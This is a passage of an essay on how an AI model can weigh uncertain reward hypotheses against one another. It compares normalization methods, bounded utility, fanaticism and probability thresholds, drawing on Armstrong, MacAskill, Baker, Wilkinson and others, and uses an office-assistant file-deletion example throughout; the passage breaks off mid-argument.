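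In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong explains most of these statistics as prices. Min-max is the most that someone with a given reward function would pay to take a decision away from an enemy who wants the worst result. Mean-max is the most they would pay to take it away from a random process. Mean difference is what they would pay to move from the worse to the better of two outcomes drawn at random. Variance can't be read as a price in this way because it depends on squares.

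The methods differ most when a hypothesis has a few extreme options. In the next table, three hypotheses each give ten options raw scores of either 0 or 1. The table shows the gap between each hypothesis's top and bottom scores after normalization. A larger gap gives a hypothesis more influence per unit of credence.

| Hypothesis | Min-max | Mean-max | Variance | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
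| One disaster, nine fine options | 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| One triumph, nine poor options | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Five good options, five bad | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Mean-max gives the disaster nine times as much influence as the triumph. MacAskill and colleagues count this against mean-max because the two hypotheses are mirror images and they see no reason to treat very good and very bad outcomes differently. A designer worried about accidents might see a reason. The only-copy hypothesis resembles the disaster in the first row, while a mugger's offer of a fortune for one particular action resembles the triumph in the second.

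### Armstrong's axioms

Armstrong worked on the problem with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord and came away with a different favourite. *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory* gives the axioms Armstrong would like a method to satisfy:

- **Relevant data:** two reward functions that agree about everything the agent can do are interchangeable.
- **Continuity:** a small change in the credences makes only a small change in the combined reward function.
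- **Individual normalization:** the agent rescales each hypothesis without looking at the others, then adds them up by credence.
- **Symmetry:** relabeling the agent's strategies makes no difference.
- **Reflection:** a reward function and its exact negative get the same scaling.
- **Cloning indifference:** adding a duplicate of an existing strategy makes no difference.
- **Irrelevance:** an observation that matters on none of the hypotheses makes no difference. (Armstrong states a weak and a strong version.)

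All four methods satisfy the first four axioms, but only min-max also satisfies the rest. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong calls it the "dumbest" method and remarks that it has surprisingly good properties.

Mean-max fails cloning indifference, as the file example shows. With one way to delete the file and one way to keep it, the assistant deletes it under mean-max. Suppose the assistant can instead keep the file in eleven equally good ways, perhaps by choosing among eleven identical folders. On the clutter hypothesis, the average option is now close to the worst, so the gap between best and average is 11/12. On the only-copy hypothesis, the average is close to the best, and the gap is 1,000/12. After normalization, deleting gains 0.9 × 12/11, or about 0.98, on the first hypothesis and loses 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 on the second, so the assistant now keeps the file, just because it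 has more folders to choose from.

When rewards are normalised by variance or mean difference, irrelevant observations can change how much influence a hypothesis has. Suppose a decision matters under only one hypothesis, and the assistant will first see whether a memo is in blue or black ink, each with probability 1/2. A strategy must then specify an action for each colour. The expected reward of a random strategy averages two independent choices, which halves its variance. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation raises that hypothesis's influence by about 41%, although the ink colour doesn't affect the reward. Armstrong calls this "a big worry" because a designer can't leave irrelevant details out of the model.

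Armstrong has a reservation about min-max because its scale depends on the worst possible outcome, which "seems like something that opens the utility up to extortion". An outsider could, for example, make possible an outcome that is terrible under one hypothesis. That widens the hypothesis's range, so the agent divides by a larger number and the hypothesis has less influence over ordinary choices. *Simple theory* sets extortion aside on the ground that an agent unsure of its own utility function has only itself as an opponent. The hypotheses can't threaten each other, but other people can still change what the agent is able to do.

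Armstrong ultimately prefers mean-max, because an agent's job is to improve on a random policy, but concedes that the joint work "in a certain sense" failed to find a method that was better in every way. Armstrong also notes that all the methods give the same recommendation when two hypotheses are exact mirror images of each other across the agent's strategies.

### The case for variance

MacAskill and colleagues start from the "principle of equal say", which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the agent's decisions. In their example against min-max, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory on which every act is either permissible or absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

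When min-max scaling is applied to everything Sophie might ever do, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one, so she tells the truth. If saving her family is worth four happy lives, lying gains only four parts in 20 billion of the utilitarian scale, and her credence in absolutism would have to fall to about 2 in 10 billion before she lied. Min-max gives this advantage to any theory with only two categories, because a choice between them spans the whole scale, whereas most choices on a theory with rare extremes span a tiny fraction of it. Scaling by variance reduces the imbalance because it depends on the spread of all the options, including those in the middle.

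Two formal arguments support using variance. One treats a reward function over *n* options as a point in *n*-dimensional space. The functions that give every option the same score form a line, and a hypothesis on that line would have no influence. MacAskill and colleagues therefore measure a theory's influence by its distance from the line. In the file example, the coordinates are the scores for deleting and keeping, so the clutter hypothesis is at (1, 0) and the only-copy hypothesis is at (−1,000, 0). Their distances from the line are about 0.7 and 707, and giving them equal influence means rescaling both to the same distance.

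With ordinary Euclidean distance, the distance from the line is proportional to the standard deviation, so this argument yields variance normalization. If distance is instead the largest change in any one coordinate, the argument yields min-max. If it is the sum of the changes, the argument yields a method that equalizes the average distance from the median option. MacAskill and colleagues find Euclidean distance the most natural but admit that it isn't obviously right.

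The other argument uses voting power, a term from political science for the chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose we don't know how the agent will divide its credence among theories, and we add a tiny amount of credence to one of them. If equal say means that this extra credence is equally likely to change the decision whichever theory receives it, mean difference is the right method. But changing the decision adds more value, as the theory measures it, in an important case than in a trivial one. If equal say means that the extra credence produces an equal gain in expected value, measured on the same scale the agent uses to choose, variance is the only method that qualifies.

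Both arguments depend on equal say, and an overseer has little reason to want it. MacAskill and colleagues themselves mention the objection that theories, unlike people, can't suffer unfair treatment. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They argue only that variance is the best of the statistical methods, and they leave open whether to use such a method at all. If the overseer really would lose a thousand times more under the only-copy hypothesis, giving that hypothesis equal say per unit of credence misrepresents what is at stake.

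### Which options to count

Each of these statistics depends on a set of options, and changing the set can reverse a decision. Suppose the assistant could also wipe the whole drive, which scores −99 on the clutter hypothesis and −1,000 on the only-copy hypothesis. It would never choose this option, but adding it widens the range on the clutter hypothesis to 100, from −99 to 1, so the rescaled gain from deleting the file shrinks to 0.01. Min-max now gives 0.991 to keeping the file and 0.9 to deleting it. The other three methods also switch to keeping it.

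The assistant does the right thing here by luck. Adding an option that is catastrophic only on the hypothesis with the real warning could just as easily shrink that warning until it no longer affects the choice. Economists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Armstrong notes that every normalization method has this flaw unless it lets one hypothesis dictate the result or sometimes picks an option that is worse than another on every hypothesis.

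Designers can make the scale less dependent on the menu by normalizing over many decisions at once. MacAskill and colleagues call this the broad version, and they call normalizing separately in each decision the narrow version. They prefer the broad version, partly because any narrow method can produce cyclical choices. For example, if three hypotheses with equal credence rank three options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, a narrow method picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, because it takes a majority vote on each pair.

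Their main reason is that, under the broad version, some decisions can matter more than others within a hypothesis. Suppose the assistant makes a thousand decisions about files. Every decision has a gap of 1 on the clutter hypothesis, while on the only-copy hypothesis 999 have a gap of 1 and the last has a gap of 1,000. The average range is 1 on the clutter hypothesis and about 2 on the only-copy hypothesis, so losing the file still counts as a loss of about 500. Deleting it has an expected score of 0.9 − 50 = −49.1, so the assistant keeps it. If the average variance is used instead, the case for keeping the file is still about three and a half times as strong as the case for deleting it.

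The broad version needs a probability for every decision the agent might face. MacAskill and colleagues propose using the agent's fundamental prior, its probabilities before it has learned anything, so that the scale doesn't change as the agent learns. They accept that people could rarely calculate this, and say their account describes the correct choice whether or not anyone can use it as a procedure. An AI system does need a procedure, and a bad estimate of how often irreplaceable files come up would change how much weight it gives them. Baker notes that a book by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord from the same year tentatively favours using only the options at hand.

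### Stakes-insensitivity

Baker objects that normalization makes an agent insensitive to differences in stakes. He imagines someone with equal credence in two outlooks. One is Peter Singer's demanding view that affluent people must give up a great deal to relieve suffering. The other is Dudeism, a religion inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski*, which advises everyone to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should put far more time and money into helping others than into bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. But normalization gives the two outlooks equal weight in the decision.

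The charge applies fully to narrow normalization, as the deleted file shows. It applies only partly to broad normalization, because a particular decision can still be unusually important under one hypothesis. But no version can represent one hypothesis as having higher stakes in general. Baker's case depends on such a difference, since nearly every choice is weighty on Singer's view and almost none is on Dudeism.

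A defender of normalization would accept this drawback in order to ignore muggers. Baker doubts that any method based on maximizing an expectation can respond to ordinary differences in stakes and still resist fanatical ones. He suggests that a theory with an entirely different structure might do better. A capped common scale is a compromise, since it responds to stakes up to the cap and ignores any excess. But it still requires the comparison of units that normalization was meant to replace.

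### Choosing worse on every hypothesis

Another objection doesn't depend on comparing stakes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that an agent that avoids comparing units can follow a plan with a lower expected value than an available alternative on every theory it takes seriously. Gustafsson mainly targets the rule of following the moral theory with the most credence, but the argument also applies to min-max and variance normalization when they are done separately for each decision.

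Suppose an agent gives credence 0.5 to each of two hypotheses, A and B. It is about to receive evidence that will raise one of them to 0.6, and the evidence also determines which choice it faces. These are the values:

| Evidence favours | Option | Value if A is right | Value if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Risky | 5 | 1 |
| A | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| B | Risky | 1 | 5 |
| B | Safe | 4 | 4 |

In each case there are two options, so the normalized agent takes a majority vote and picks the risky option by 0.6 to 0.4. If A is right, the evidence favours A with probability 0.6 and the agent gets 5. With probability 0.4 the evidence is misleading and the agent gets 1. The agent therefore averages 3.4, while the safe option would always give 4. The same calculation holds if B is right, so the plan is worse than the safe option whichever hypothesis is true, measured in that hypothesis's own units.

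The agent goes wrong because it ignores the size of the gaps. On either hypothesis, winning the vote adds 1 and losing it subtracts 3, and the evidence isn't reliable enough to make that a good bet. It may seem artificial that the evidence determines the choice, so Gustafsson gives a longer version in which a separate chance event determines it, with the same result.

Several replies are possible. The agent could adopt the best plan at the start and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring new evidence about which theory is right, and that nothing makes the starting moment special. The agent could instead normalize over all possible options, but some theories have no best or worst option, and Baker argues that such unbounded theories are credible. MacAskill and colleagues propose that the agent use its fundamental prior, but Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone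 should do now depends on the probabilities they had long ago.

These answers are more convincing when applied to people than to machines. A person's moral life has no natural starting point, but an AI system has a design stage, when its designers have to fix some of its decision rule. If they normalize once over a whole range of expected tasks and keep that scale afterwards, the agent avoids the trap.

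A common scale avoids the trap even if it is arbitrary. Suppose the designers count each unit on A as worth ten units on B. The agent then takes the risky option when the evidence favours A and the safe option when it favours B, for an expected value of 4.6 if A is right and 2.8 if B is right. This plan may be a bad compromise, but no other plan beats it on both hypotheses. Gustafsson concludes that maximizing expected value at a fixed exchange rate may be the best approach despite the arbitrariness.

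### Experiments with trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) applied these ideas from philosophy to trained agents in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They built small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent intervenes. In the basic version, the agent can stand on a switch that diverts the trolley toward one bystander. Under utilitarianism, the score is minus the number of people harmed. Under deontology, which judges acts by rules, diverting the trolley scores −1, while doing nothing scores 0 because the agent didn't cause the harm.

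The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, and each run took less than a day on a single processor. During training, X varied between 1 and 10, and the credences varied too. Ecoffet and Lehman then mapped the agent's choice for 300 values of X and 300 divisions of credence. They trained each variant only once, so the maps illustrate the methods' behaviour but don't measure how reliably training produces it.

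"Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty" compares Nash voting with variance voting. In Nash voting, a separate learner for each theory allocates a fixed budget of votes for or against the available actions. The agent weights each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. In variance voting, the agent estimates each action's long-run value under each theory, divides each theory's values by their standard deviation, and adds the results, weighted by credence.

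Nash voting was insensitive to the stakes in the basic problem. Each learner used its whole voting budget on its preferred action, so the theory with more credence won whether X was 2 or 10. When an episode contained two trolley problems in a row, the learners sometimes saved votes for the second, and the agent became somewhat sensitive to the stakes. Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes in both cases.

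That seems to conflict with the majority-vote result for two options. The results differ because Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over all the states the agent encountered, whether few or many people were on the track, which makes their method a broad one. In a rough calculation that ignores movement around the grid, the agent needs about 84% credence in utilitarianism before it diverts the trolley at X = 2, and about 37% at X = 10. If it normalized each episode separately, it would need 50% in both cases.

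Another version added a compromise option. The agent could push a large man onto the track (−1 on utilitarianism, −4 on deontology), divert the trolley towards two people (−2 and −1), or do nothing (−X and 0). Apart from minor artifacts, Nash voting chose only pushing or doing nothing, the options ranked highest by the two theories. Variance voting diverted the trolley when the credences in the two theories were fairly close.

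Variance voting did badly when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, which scored −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. The agent never took this action, but adding it increased the spread of the utilitarian scores much more than that of the deontological ones, and in many situations the agent stopped diverting the trolley and did nothing. By the same rough calculation, the credence needed to divert the trolley at X = 10 rises from about 37% to about 78%. Nash voting was unaffected. Deleting doomsday would solve this case, since it is the worst option on both theories, but Ecoffet and Lehman don't see how to extend this fix to harder cases.

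With a plain average and no normalization, multiplying the deontological penalty by ten strongly affected what the agent did, even though this leaves that theory's preferences unchanged. Variance voting produced the same result with either penalty.

*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) combines AI models based on different ethical theories. For theories that only rank options, it treats the models' output probabilities as a ranking, because a probability doesn't measure how good an action is. This avoids comparing units but loses information about how much is at stake.

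In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) let the credence in a theory vary between actions, depending on how well the theory can judge each one. In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either a patient or a hospital's insulin supply. The robot has too little time to predict how long the blockade will last, so it gives utilitarianism less weight when it evaluates saving the insulin. They prove that many ways of combining theories can then lead to choosing an option that is worse than another on every theory.

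Suppose saving the insulin scores 10 on utilitarianism and 2 on deontology, and saving the patient scores 9 and 1. With equal credences, the insulin wins by 6 to 5. If the robot cuts the weight of utilitarianism to a tenth for the insulin only, and rescales the weights to sum to 1, the insulin's score falls to about 2.7 and the patient wins. Szabo and Modgil regard this reversal as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. With unequal weights, adding a constant to both utilitarian scores can also change which option wins. Adding 100 would raise the patient's total by 50 and the insulin's by only about 9, so designers would have to justify the zero point of each hypothesis as well as its unit.

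### Fixing the exchange rate

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested choosing one thing that matters under every hypothesis, such as one dollar, and giving it the same value under all of them. This sets the scale by the trade-offs an agent faces, whereas min-max sets it by a best and worst case that may never arise.

An office could use an hour of the overseer's time as the unit. If an unnecessary file takes a few seconds to scroll past and losing the only copy means days of extra work, the ratio of 1 to 1,000 is meaningful and the designers have a reason to keep it. They can then cap the common scale. Suppose a tidy drive and a deleted junk file are each worth 1, and no outcome can be worth more than 500 or less than −500. In the shared-drive case, leaving the drive alone has an expected reward of at most 0.001 × 500 = 0.5, so the assistant still tidies. In the file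 case, the expected loss from deleting is 0.1 × 500 = 50, so the assistant keeps the file. Any cap between 9 and 999 gets both cases right, while applying min-max to each decision separately gets only the shared-drive case right.

A poorly chosen reference good can give one hypothesis too much influence. If a dollar is given the same value under every hypothesis, then everything else gets a very large value under a hypothesis where the overseer hardly cares about money, and that hypothesis gains enormous influence. The commenter proposed using a broad basket of resources instead of a single one.

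Spending can also change the exchange rate between hypotheses. If each extra dollar matters less than the one before, a hypothesis that receives little money has a high value per dollar. Equalizing the value of a dollar across hypotheses then shrinks all of that hypothesis's rewards, so it receives even less, and in the limit it gets nothing. The commenter thought this ruled out the proposal for moral uncertainty but still considered it sane for value learning, where the hypotheses all describe the same person. Value learning still needs a cap, because a mugger can also state a threat in dollars.

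## Bounded utility and fanaticism in philosophy

An agent with capped utility ignores any increase in the stakes beyond the cap. Philosophers disagree about whether that is ever reasonable, and the main alternative is fanaticism. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines this as the claim that for any probability above zero and any finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* so large that getting *V* with that probability is better than getting *v* for certain.

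Wilkinson imagines a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future, and the donation has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. A donor who maximizes expected value funds the research even if the chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The donor would make the same choice if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

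Most people sometimes act on small probabilities, for example by skipping a family party because a cough might be COVID. Fanatics go further and treat no probability as too small to act on. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) divides the view into two ideas, that some things are extremely valuable and that a tiny chance of such a thing can be worth a large sacrifice. Someone who rejects fanaticism can deny the first idea and hold that value itself has a limit, or accept that value is unlimited but make decisions with a bounded utility function.

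### The trilemma

Beckstead and Thomas show that avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of winning it by a tenth of a percent.

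Each trade looks like a good one. After 50,000 of them, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability below 1 in 10²¹, and dies that night. The general argument runs as follows:

1. Start with any good, for certain.
2. Suppose that a slight drop in probability can always be made up for by a large enough increase in the prize. Then there is a chain of trades, each an improvement on the last, that ends at any tiny probability we like.
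3. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first.
4. So a tiny chance of a vast good is better than the certain good, whatever the certain good was. That is fanaticism.

To avoid the conclusion, we have to reject step 2 or step 3. Rejecting step 2 is timidity, the view that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. Rejecting step 3 means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this possibility aside. It isn't open to an agent that ranks its options by a single expected score, because the ordering of numbers is transitive.

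A bounded utility function leads to timidity. The table compares an agent that maximizes expected years with one that maximizes its expected score, where *v* years score *v*/(*v* + 1).

| Trades accepted | Years | Probability | Expected years | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.908 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 | 0.99601 |
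| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 9,960 | 0.99591 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻²¹ | about 10⁴⁹'⁹⁷⁸ | below 10⁻²¹ |

The first agent never stops trading. The second accepts three trades and refuses the fourth, however large the prize. A thousand years already scores about 0.999001. The fourth trade multiplies the probability of getting the prize by 0.999, so even a prize with a perfect score of 1 would count for only 0.999, which is less than the agent already has.

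Unlike the first agent, the bounded agent is also guaranteed to keep at least an even chance of winning something, however the devil arranges his offers. This is because its original ticket scores 0.5, it accepts only trades that raise the expected score, and no prize scores more than 1.

An agent that maximizes expected utility is fanatical exactly when its utility is unbounded. It prefers a chance *p* of a prize to a certain good only if the prize has more than 1/*p* times the good's utility. If utility is unbounded, such a prize exists for every *p* above zero, but if utility is bounded, no prize is large enough once *p* is sufficiently small.

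Wilkinson thinks the fact that fanaticism sounds absurd is only weak evidence against it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. Beckstead and Thomas add that anyone offered a tiny chance of an enormous payoff in real life would wonder whether they were being tricked or hallucinating, and this may affect how we react to a thought experiment that rules those things out. An AI system that reads an email claiming enormous stakes has the same grounds for suspicion.

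### What timidity costs

One of Wilkinson's objections to bounded utility is that it violates scale independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it stays so when we multiply every value in both by the same positive number. His example has two options, a certain 1 or a 90% chance of 2. On the scale *v*/(*v* + 1), the certain option scores 0.5 and the gamble 0.6, so the agent gambles. If we multiply the values by ten, the certain 10 scores 0.91 and the 90% chance of 20 scores 0.86, so the agent chooses the certain option.

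Wilkinson objects to this because, if value has no natural unit, calling two outcomes 1 and 2 describes the same facts as calling them 10 and 20, and a choice shouldn't depend on which description we use. The objection is weaker against a designer who has fixed the unit, for instance as an hour of the overseer's time. Even then, an agent with a curved scale has an attitude to risk that depends on the size of the job. A scale that rises in a straight line to its cap avoids this for jobs that stay under the cap.

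Someone who rejects fanaticism can keep scale independence, but Wilkinson finds the result just as implausible. For some pair of probabilities, as close together as we like, no prize at the lower probability, however large, is better than even a tiny prize at the higher one. Bounded utility avoids this problem by giving up scale independence, but rules that ignore small probabilities do not avoid it.

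Beckstead and Thomas also break one timid judgment into a series of small steps. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid theory implies that no number of lives saved with a 9.9% chance would be better. The first step changes the raffle so that 99 wins in 100 save 10,000 people and the other saves 999. The second step changes those numbers to 100,000 and 998. After a thousand steps, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and the remaining wins save nobody. A theory that doesn't prefer this to the original raffle must hold that at least one step is not an improvement, although each step saves ten times as many people in 99% of wins and only one fewer in the rest.

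Near the limits of the scale, small differences can outweigh enormous ones. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) describes a coin toss in which heads creates many happy lives and tails gives one person a headache. In a second toss, heads creates vastly more happy lives and tails gives two people headaches. If the happy lives in the first toss already bring the total value close to the upper limit, a bounded theory prefers that toss because one fewer person gets a headache on tails.

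The lower limit is more worrying for safety. Suppose a loss of *v* scores −*v*/(*v* + 1). A certain loss of 9 scores −0.9, and an 89% chance of losing a million scores −0.89, so the agent takes the gamble even though its expected loss is 890,000. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness especially hard to defend, because additional years of suffering don't seem to matter less when there have already been many.

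An agent with bounded utility can also give great weight to unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that earlier generations hid a terrible past. If the past was good, the total value of the world is already near its limit, so further benefits add very little. The agent may therefore prefer an action that helps a few people if the past was terrible to one that helps everyone if it was good.

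An office assistant that scored the overall state of the office could make the same mistake. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that the total value is 9,999 and assigns a 0.1% chance that the accounts are wrong and the total is 9. One action adds 100 if the accounts are right, and another adds 1 if they are wrong. The first raises the expected score by about one millionth and the second by about nine millionths, so the assistant acts on the unlikely hypothesis. The bound keeps these amounts tiny, but it doesn't stop a remote possibility from deciding what the assistant does.

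### Better for no one and worse for some

Kosonen also proves that if a theory adds up people's wellbeing and then applies a bounded utility function to the total, it sometimes chooses a prospect that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Such a theory violates Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else.

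In a simple case, Alice is the only person affected, and she can either have a wellbeing of 1 for certain or toss a coin for 2.2 or 0. If what is good for Alice is her expected wellbeing, the toss is better for her, because its expected wellbeing is 1.1. But when the scale *v*/(*v* + 1) is applied to total wellbeing, the certain option scores 0.5 and the toss has an expected score of 0.34, so the theory ranks the option that is worse for Alice higher.

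Kosonen's second case answers the possible reply that Alice should be cautious too, and measure what is good for her on the same curved scale. Alice can take a certain 1 or a coin toss for 5 or 0.5. On the curved scale, the toss scores 0.58 and the certain option 0.5, so the toss is better for her. Kosonen then adds other people whose total wellbeing is 99 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, whatever Alice does.

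| | Total if heads | Total if tails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice tosses for it | 104 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Alice takes the certain 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.75 |

Alice's gain on heads now hardly counts, because the other people have pushed the total close to the limit, while her loss on tails counts in full. Kosonen shows that some case like this exists for every utility function of total wellbeing that is bounded above and below, whatever we assume about individuals' attitudes to risk.

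According to the economist John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, if expected utility describes both what is good for each person and what is good overall, and Ex Ante Pareto holds, then overall utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. If there is no limit on how many people there might be, an equally weighted sum has no limit either.

This matters when the overseer is a body of many people. Designers who add up the members' rewards and then bound the total will get cases like Alice's. For a fixed group, they can instead bound each member's reward before adding, which respects Ex Ante Pareto as long as each bounded reward correctly ranks the gambles for that member. But the combined scale then gets wider with every member. With a thousand members on scales from 0 to 1, the combined scale runs from 0 to 1,000, so a hypothesis with a credence of about 0.001 can outweigh a difference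 of 1.

### The case against unbounded utility

Unbounded utility has problems of its own, and most of them come from the St Petersburg gamble. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is 2ⁿ units of utility if that takes *n* tosses. Each possible value of *n* adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite.

Continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory, rules this out. It requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a gamble with a small enough chance of X, and Z otherwise, is worse than Y. But if X is the St Petersburg gamble, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of X has infinite expected utility and so beats any Y with finite utility. As Kosonen notes, the standard axioms therefore imply a bounded utility function, which is the orthodox view in decision theory.

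Russell and Isaacs (2021) turned the gamble into a money pump, a series of choices in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. In Kosonen's account of their argument, the agent holds a ticket for a version of the gamble that pays one unit more in every case. Once the coin has landed, the prize is finite, so the agent would pay $100 to swap it for a fresh St Petersburg ticket. The agent foresees this, so before the coin lands it pays $50 to make sure nobody offers the swap, so that it keeps the ticket it already had.

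Baker cites Russell and Isaacs, along with Vann McGee's *An Airtight Dutch Book* (1999), for the view that an individual's utility function should be bounded. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Unbounded stakes make one easy to build. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and offer an agent this series of bets, measured in utility:

| Bet | Agent loses | Agent wins | Expected gain |
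|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first heads is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 if the first heads is on toss 2 | 9 if it is on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 10 if the first heads is on toss 3 | 21 if it is on toss 4 | 1/16 |

In each later bet, the loss is one more than the previous bet's win, and the win is one more than twice that loss. Every bet has a positive expected gain, so the agent accepts them all. It then loses exactly 1 overall, no matter which toss gives the first heads. If the first heads comes on toss 3, for example, the agent wins 9 on the second bet and loses 10 on the third. Because the losses more than double each time, nobody can keep the series going against an agent with a bounded scale.

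A commenter on *Why I'm a fanatic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nearly all the arguments for the axioms for finite gambles also support the versions for infinite gambles, which imply bounded utility. A fanatic who blames the trouble on infinite gambles and keeps the axioms only for finite ones therefore weakens the case for the finite axioms.

Beckstead and Thomas show that some of the trouble affects every fanatical theory, even one that doesn't use expected utility. Given any certain finite good, a fanatic prefers a tiny chance of some sufficiently larger finite good. An infinite good is better still, so a fanatic also prefers any chance of an infinite good to any certain finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are nearly certain, and correct, that infinite value is impossible. If these descendants were fanatics, they would probably spend almost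 everything they had looking for infinite value instead of building a utopia.

Russell weakens one of the charges against timidity, that it makes choices depend on distant events we can't affect. This charge relies on separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected lives to two prospects never changes which is better. Let W be a St Petersburg gamble in happy lives. Prospect X flips an extra coin and gives 1 life on heads, or one less than twice what W gives on tails. Prospect Y swaps the payoffs for heads and tails.

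W is better than X and better than Y, since it is at least as likely to reach any given number of lives and more likely to reach some numbers. By separability, two copies of W in separate galaxies are then better than X in one and Y in the other. When W gives 4 lives, one of X and Y gives 1 and the other gives 7, so both combinations total 8. The totals also match in every other outcome, so the two combinations are equally good, which is a contradiction. Fanatics therefore can't keep separability in full either, although Russell shows that restricted versions of it still support fanaticism.

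Like de Blanc's theorem, the arguments from Dutch books and the St Petersburg gamble support bounding utility, but any bound satisfies them, however high. Protecting against an unlikely hypothesis requires a much tighter bound, and the tighter the bound, the sooner the drawbacks of timidity appear in ordinary decisions.

### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent could ignore possibilities below some probability threshold instead of limiting the stakes. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in the 18th century as a solution to the St Petersburg paradox. Kosonen lists several suggested thresholds. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, and Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. In 2019, Bradley Monton suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the threshold can reasonably vary between people.

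None of these would help with the shared drive. Hypothesis 2 has a credence of 1 in 1,000, which is above even Buffon's threshold, so the assistant would count M in full. Designers would need a much higher threshold, and then the assistant would ignore risks that any careful employee would take seriously.

The simple version also depends on how finely the designers divide the hypotheses, as the example of the 600 separate reasons for leaving the drive alone showed. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, which ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme ends, except to break ties. Tail discounting would count the 600 reasons together, because they all make leaving the drive alone turn out well.

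Armstrong's anti-Pascaline agent is a similar design for an AI system. For each policy, it finds the utility that the policy has only a small probability ε of exceeding, and treats any higher utility as equal to it. It limits very low utilities in the same way, then maximizes the expected value of the adjusted utilities. If ε is 0.01, the assistant tidies the shared drive whatever M is, but if ε is 0.0001, the cut-off no longer affects Hypothesis 2 and M counts in full.

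That jump is the main weakness of any threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that an agent that ignores chances below 0.00001 will still give up any certain good for a 0.000011 chance of something big enough. A bounded scale has no such jump, since the influence of a hypothesis grows in proportion to its credence. This matters because an AI system's credences are rough estimates, and with a threshold, a small error in one of them could move a hypothesis from having no influence to having complete control.

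Small risks also add up across decisions and across agents. In one of Kosonen's cases, people in a crowded area celebrate by firing a gun into the air. The chance that the bullet hits any particular person is small enough to ignore, yet it will probably hit somebody. Similarly, if a million copies of a software agent each ignore an independent one-in-a-million chance of deleting something vital, the chance that at least one copy deletes something vital is about 63%. Armstrong's agent reduces this problem by choosing a whole policy instead of judging each decision separately, but that doesn't help if the copies choose their policies independently.

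Ordinary aversion to risk isn't enough to avoid fanaticism. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent transforms the probabilities, for example by squaring them, before multiplying. For the shared drive, squaring turns 0.001 into one in a million, so M has to exceed about a million instead of about a thousand before the assistant leaves the drive alone, and an unbounded M can still be that large.

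In the last variant Baker considers, agents ignore whatever they know to be false. We may know that a mugger has no magic powers, but Baker doubts that anyone knows that every moral theory with enormous stakes is false. Suppose someone rejects a theory because its stakes are only just too high to believe. They would also have rejected a theory with very slightly lower stakes, which by their own standard aren't too high, so their judgement isn't reliable enough to count as knowledge.

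### Baker's argument about unbounded theories

Critics object that averaging over moral theories is vulnerable to fanaticism, as Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) note in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. Baker examines several solutions that a defender might borrow from decision theory. One of them is the bounded utility function, and the argument for it has two premises and a conclusion:

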